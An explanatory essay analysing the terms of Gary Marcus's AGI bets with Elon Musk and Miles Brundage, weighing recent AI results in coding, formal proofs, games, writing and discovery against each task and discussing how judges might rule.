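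The rewrite shows that length is no longer the obstacle, but Marcus's test requires the AI to write a new program from a description in ordinary language. In a translation, the old program already defines everything the new code should do. Bun also had a test suite with a million assertions (checks that the program behaves as expected), which worked equally well on the new code. A description comes without an existing program or a test suite, and it leaves out hundreds of decisions that the AI has to guess or know to ask about.

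Sumner was also far from the non-expert user in Marcus's wording, since he had written the first version of Bun. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to carry patterns from one language to the other, tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448, and then watched the work for most of the 11 days. For each instance of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. They caught errors that had got past the compiler, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

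Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) better shows how models perform when the instructions are incomplete. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, gave models tasks from open-source projects and graded the results by standards that the projects' maintainers would apply before accepting a change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%. Solutions that fail an essential requirement score zero, but others can earn partial credit, so these figures are not pass rates. Cognition writes that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. The tasks involve changing existing software, but those weaknesses would matter even more when building a program from scratch.

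The strongest evidence on the "bug-free" requirement comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. In "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026), Anthropic described how Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them first. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary testing gives. But people had already written the libraries, and each proof rules out only the faults that somebody thought to define, so a program with perfect memory safety can still send an invoice to the wrong customer.

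Nobody can show that a long program has no bugs of any kind, and almost every professional programmer would fail Marcus's coding test if it were read literally. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls the original condition "silly" and "untestable", and replaces it with a requirement of no more bugs than a human programmer would leave. It also drops the ban on gluing libraries together, since human programmers use libraries all the time. The looser standard fits Marcus's definition of AGI, which requires reliability comparable to a human's.

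### Proofs

In autumn 2026 AI agents formalized two of the most famous proofs in mathematics, rewriting them in a language a computer can check. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (November 2026).

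The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a much bigger job. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math announced in "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

Both projects bear on Marcus's fifth test more directly than the Riemann proof does, because the test is about converting proofs that people have already published. They also show that length and difficulty no longer prevent a proof from being converted. They leave some doubt about whether AI can convert "arbitrary" proofs, because companies chose these two theorems and put large teams of agents on them with expert direction. The test covers any proof in the literature, including an obscure paper whose author skips half the steps. Most papers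 are thousands of pages shorter than the classification, though, so the remaining difficulty is probably vague arguments and missing background theory.

Some published proofs are also wrong. Axiom's work exposed errors in the classification literature, most of them minor. An AI can't faithfully convert a false step into one that a computer will accept, so it has to repair the argument or report the mistake. A sensible version of the test would therefore set a pass mark below 100%. Manifold's question *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* sets it at 75% of the proofs in mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2029. A trial on a few hundred randomly chosen papers could show how close current systems are. After the autumn's results, a score above 75% would not be surprising.

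### How the wording could decide the result

Marcus invited Musk to get in touch so that they could "agree to the ground rules", so he probably expected to negotiate the missing terms. Musk did not reply, and the terms remain unsettled, including the exact deadline. Musk spoke of AGI *by* 2029 and Marcus of what AI will not be able to do *in* 2029, so the deadline could be the start or the end of that year. The Manifold questions use the end, which is the more natural reading of Marcus's sentences. At the recent pace of progress, the extra twelve months could change the result.

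The single-system rule is easier to satisfy now that the same general models answer questions about books, write software and formalize proofs. But dozens of agents worked together on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Marcus's clarification does not cover whether a team of agents counts as one system.

The missing thresholds matter most. If the standard is roughly what a competent person can do, the novel and proof tests look close to passed in December 2026, and success with either films or code would give Musk's side the third pass it needs. By that standard, Marcus would be more likely to lose than to win. If "bug-free" and "arbitrary" are taken literally, perhaps no system will ever pass the code and proof tests. An AI would then have to pass all three other tests, including cooking, and the objection about robot hardware would apply after all.

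## What would settle the bet with Miles Brundage?

Musk never replied to Marcus, but Miles Brundage agreed to a bet. Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness, before leaving in October 2024. He has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for independent safety audits of the top AI labs, according to Fortune (2026).

Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The bet is about what will happen rather than what either man hopes for. Both worry about very rapid progress, and Brundage thinks there should be "brakes".

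Marcus and Brundage expected the first four tasks on their list to be within reach of ordinary adults, the next two to need experts, and the last four to push the most proficient humans to their limits.

| Task | Human level | In the Musk offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
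| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | No |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Expert | Yes |
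| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient | No |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient | No |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can verify | Most proficient | Yes |

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

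Different systems may do different tasks, provided they are not ten completely separate systems. This is looser than the single-system rule that Marcus attached to the Musk offer. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, since nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without having seen a film, but they cannot build a completely bespoke system for one task. The suggested rough limit for each task is $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work.

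A task can count even if nobody has attempted it by the deadline. The judges have to decide whether it was technically feasible by then at a modest cost, so Brundage doesn't lose a point just because no company expected to profit from a task such as writing obituaries.

### What the odds show

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even on average if the probability that AI manages eight tasks in time is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Below that, the bet favors Marcus. By accepting, Marcus therefore showed only that he put the probability below 91%, and someone who put it at 80% should still have taken his side.

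Marcus and Brundage added an update advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's strong confidence. Marcus later said there was "no way" AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, which is a much better guide to what he thinks.

Brundage needed to be very confident. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 89% chance of success to give him 91% overall. They are not really independent, because one better model could improve on all of them at once, but if all ten succeeded or failed together, the chance needed for each would rise only to 91%.

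Forecasters did not share Brundage's confidence. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000. The forecast predates every result from 2026, so it is mostly useful for showing how the bet looked when the two men made it.

Losing will not leave either man poorer than winning would, because both pledged to donate their sums whoever wins. The result affects only the choice of charity. If Brundage wins, he will still give $20,000, but to a charity he chooses. He may care a great deal about where the money goes, but the odds would be stronger evidence of his confidence if winning let him keep his $20,000.

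### Why Brundage needs a masterpiece or a great discovery

Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them, the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, demand work of the highest quality with little or no human involvement. AI must do at least one of these three, and if it does only one, it must also do all seven of the others.

If AI were certain to do the other seven tasks, and the three hardest were independent and equally likely, each of the three would need a 55% chance for Brundage to break even. If AI failed one of the seven, he would need two of the three hardest, and with the same 55% chance for each, he would have only a 57% chance of winning.

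Such a failure is quite possible, for example if the judges read "bug-free" literally. The proof task also leaves little room for error. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, he and Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it, discussed a clearer version. The AI must now convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would have a 36% chance of passing. It would need to succeed on about 97% to have an even chance.

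The amendment also makes the task easier by restricting which proofs can be chosen. They may quote only theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that the AI can connect to those libraries by reading at most N extra pages. Marcus and Brundage left N "to be announced." A small N would exclude many papers that depend on long chains of earlier work. The judges would also have to decide what happens if one of the 20 published proofs turns out to be wrong.

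### New video games

AI has improved very quickly at learning unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of puzzle games without instructions. At each step, the AI receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and it has to work out the rules and goal by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares how many actions an AI takes with how many first-time human players take. A score of 100% means the AI completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

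The best verified score for a leading model on the benchmark's semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached 100%, though only with a special test setup.

The setup matters because the bet has a rule on tailoring. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with those settings. This kind of memory is useful for almost any long task, so it would be hard to call bespoke.

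Zeng and colleagues tailored their system more. They built a harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, though part of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the better result. The judges would probably allow the harness, because it is designed for games in general and the task covers almost any game.

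These puzzle games wait for the player to move, whereas many commercial games require quick reactions in a three-dimensional world. OpenAI says Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but that game dates from 2004 and has plenty of guides online. A good test for the bet would use several kinds of game released after the model was trained, including some that don't pause between its moves. AI would probably pass the test today on slow games, but this is less certain for fast ones.

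### Obituaries and legal briefs

Marcus and Brundage amended the biography and obituary task to require the length and quality of obituaries in *The New York Times*. The writing must therefore be very good, but the accuracy standard is looser than for code, because the terms rule out only "obvious" hallucinations without a basis in reliable sources. Human obituary writers also make mistakes, and newspapers print corrections.

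The judges could ask the model for obituaries of people who had died recently, so that it had no finished obituary to copy. They could then mix its obituaries with published ones and show them to experienced editors without saying which were which. The harder part may be finding new information. A good obituary often contains a story that a reporter got from a friend or sister, and an AI that only searches the web will miss it unless somebody has already published it.

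Invented cases in legal briefs became notorious in 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. This fault is among the easiest to prevent, since a program can look up every citation in a legal database before anyone files the brief, and the bet's rules would let developers add such a check. The check would not catch a brief that misdescribes a real case. That is also a serious fault, but on a literal reading it does not count as a hallucinated case.

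The bet's judges would still have to decide whether a brief was "cogent" and "persuasive". They could give an AI and several good lawyers the same record, and ask retired judges to rank the briefs blind. Both writing tasks look easier to pass by the end of 2027 than the code task, because neither demands perfection. Marcus may well disagree. In September 2026 he listed things that people can usually do and machines still struggle with, and the first was not making things up.

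### Books and screenplays

No program can check whether a novel is good, so developers can't train a model on novels in the way they train it on proofs. *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of predictions as of August 2026, has some indirect evidence. One prediction was that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into an excellent original work of interactive fiction, either a text adventure with at least ten hours of play or a visual novel (an illustrated story in which the player makes choices). The forecaster consulted two AI models, Sol and Fable, and both judged that this had clearly not happened yet.

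The prediction tests the right condition, that people contribute almost nothing after the prompt, although interactive fiction is not a Pulitzer-calibre novel and two models' opinions are weak evidence. The same forecaster noted that people already sell visual novels advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but suspected that most had involved human revision beyond a single prompt. The bet has a similar problem. In ten person-weeks, a skilled editor could read dozens of drafts, choose the best and ask for changes. It would then be hard to say that the AI had written the book with little human involvement.

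The book task requires both fiction and non-fiction, so a brilliant novel alone would not be enough. Prize-winning non-fiction often rests on years of interviews and archive work. An AI could interview people by phone, but it would need someone to handle the paper records in a county archive.

Experts also disagree about what deserves a prize. In 2012 the Pulitzer board gave no award for fiction, although its jury had proposed three finalists. Oscar voters judge screenplays after actors and a director have turned them into films, which gives those screenplays an advantage over a script that exists only on paper. The fairest comparison would therefore be a blind reading alongside scripts that earned nominations. A panel could run one for much less than the suggested cost limit.

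### Would a mathematical discovery count?

Of the three tasks, AI is probably most likely to pass the discovery task, because of its results in mathematics. But that task requires a discovery to be both paradigm-shifting and worthy of a Nobel Prize. A paradigm, in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, is the shared framework within which scientists work, and a paradigm shift replaces it, as relativity replaced Newton's account of space and time. Many Nobel Prizes have gone to discoveries that did not replace a framework, so if the judges insist on both conditions, the work of many laureates would not qualify.

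There is no Nobel prize in mathematics, and the bet's terms don't make clear whether a mathematical discovery could count as "Nobel-caliber". Brundage could argue that the phrase describes how good a discovery is, not whether it is eligible for the prize. Marcus could point to the word "scientific" and to the list's separate task about proofs.

If mathematics counts, the next question is how much humans were involved. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. According to Fortune (2026), the system used as many as 10,000 agents at once and proved that the equations "blow up" under certain conditions, meaning that their solutions stop behaving smoothly. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned how OpenAI had found its approach. The dispute matters for the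 bet because a proof that depended on other people's unpublished ideas would be a weak example of discovery without human involvement. A run with 10,000 agents may also have cost more than $1 million.

Claude's faster algorithm for 3-SAT is probably a better candidate than the Riemann proof. The model found the core of the algorithm unaided, and the result overturned a widely held assumption, which is closer to a paradigm shift than answering an old question. The Riemann proof is more famous, but Alpöge's guidance counts against it.

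A discovery in biology or physics usually requires somebody to do an experiment. The judges would have to decide whether technicians who follow an AI's instructions count as human involvement. If they do, most experimental discoveries would be ineligible. The judges would also have to assess a discovery's importance within months, whereas Nobel committees often wait decades.

### The judges

The terms require a panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage, and give it broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone they like, take months to decide, and rule on how general the successful systems are. The two men do not appear to have named any judges yet.

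Marcus forecast that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four by the end of the year. In December, Marcus reported that by his own count no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any".

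The gap between four and none is large, and Marcus did not go through the tasks one by one. He gave his count of "approximately zero" in September 2026, six days before the Navier–Stokes announcement and before the autumn's big formalizations. Brundage does not seem to have published a count. Even an honest count by either man would depend on how strictly he read words such as "reliably" and "engaging", so it can't replace a ruling by the panel.

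The panel could remove much of the doubt by publishing its standards before the deadline. It would need to set N for the proof task, say how many bugs a "bug-free" program may have, and decide whether mathematics is a science. It could then keep access to the models available on 31 December 2027 and run the trials in early 2028. The feasibility rule allows this, and it would be fairer than relying on whatever demonstrations companies had published.

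### Are the hardest tasks too hard?

In a comment below the terms, one reader objected that few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. The reader expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027, but thought that the three hardest tasks verged on superintelligence and that the terms probably favoured Marcus.

The objection is right about ordinary human ability. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI did seven of the tasks as well as a competent professional but failed the three hardest, even though such a system might meet Marcus's own definition of AGI. Marcus and Brundage deliberately combined tasks from two earlier lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans.

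On the other hand, what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for AI. Marcus and Brundage put proof conversion in the same group as prize-winning novels, and two years later AI is much closer to being able to do it than that grouping suggests. Brundage also accepted the list and offered ten-to-one odds on it.

The two men agreed that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but not that fewer than eight would be strong evidence against it. If Brundage wins, it will be very hard to deny that AI has become general. If AI succeeds at seven of the ten tasks and fails only at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, Marcus will win the bet without having shown that AGI has not arrived.
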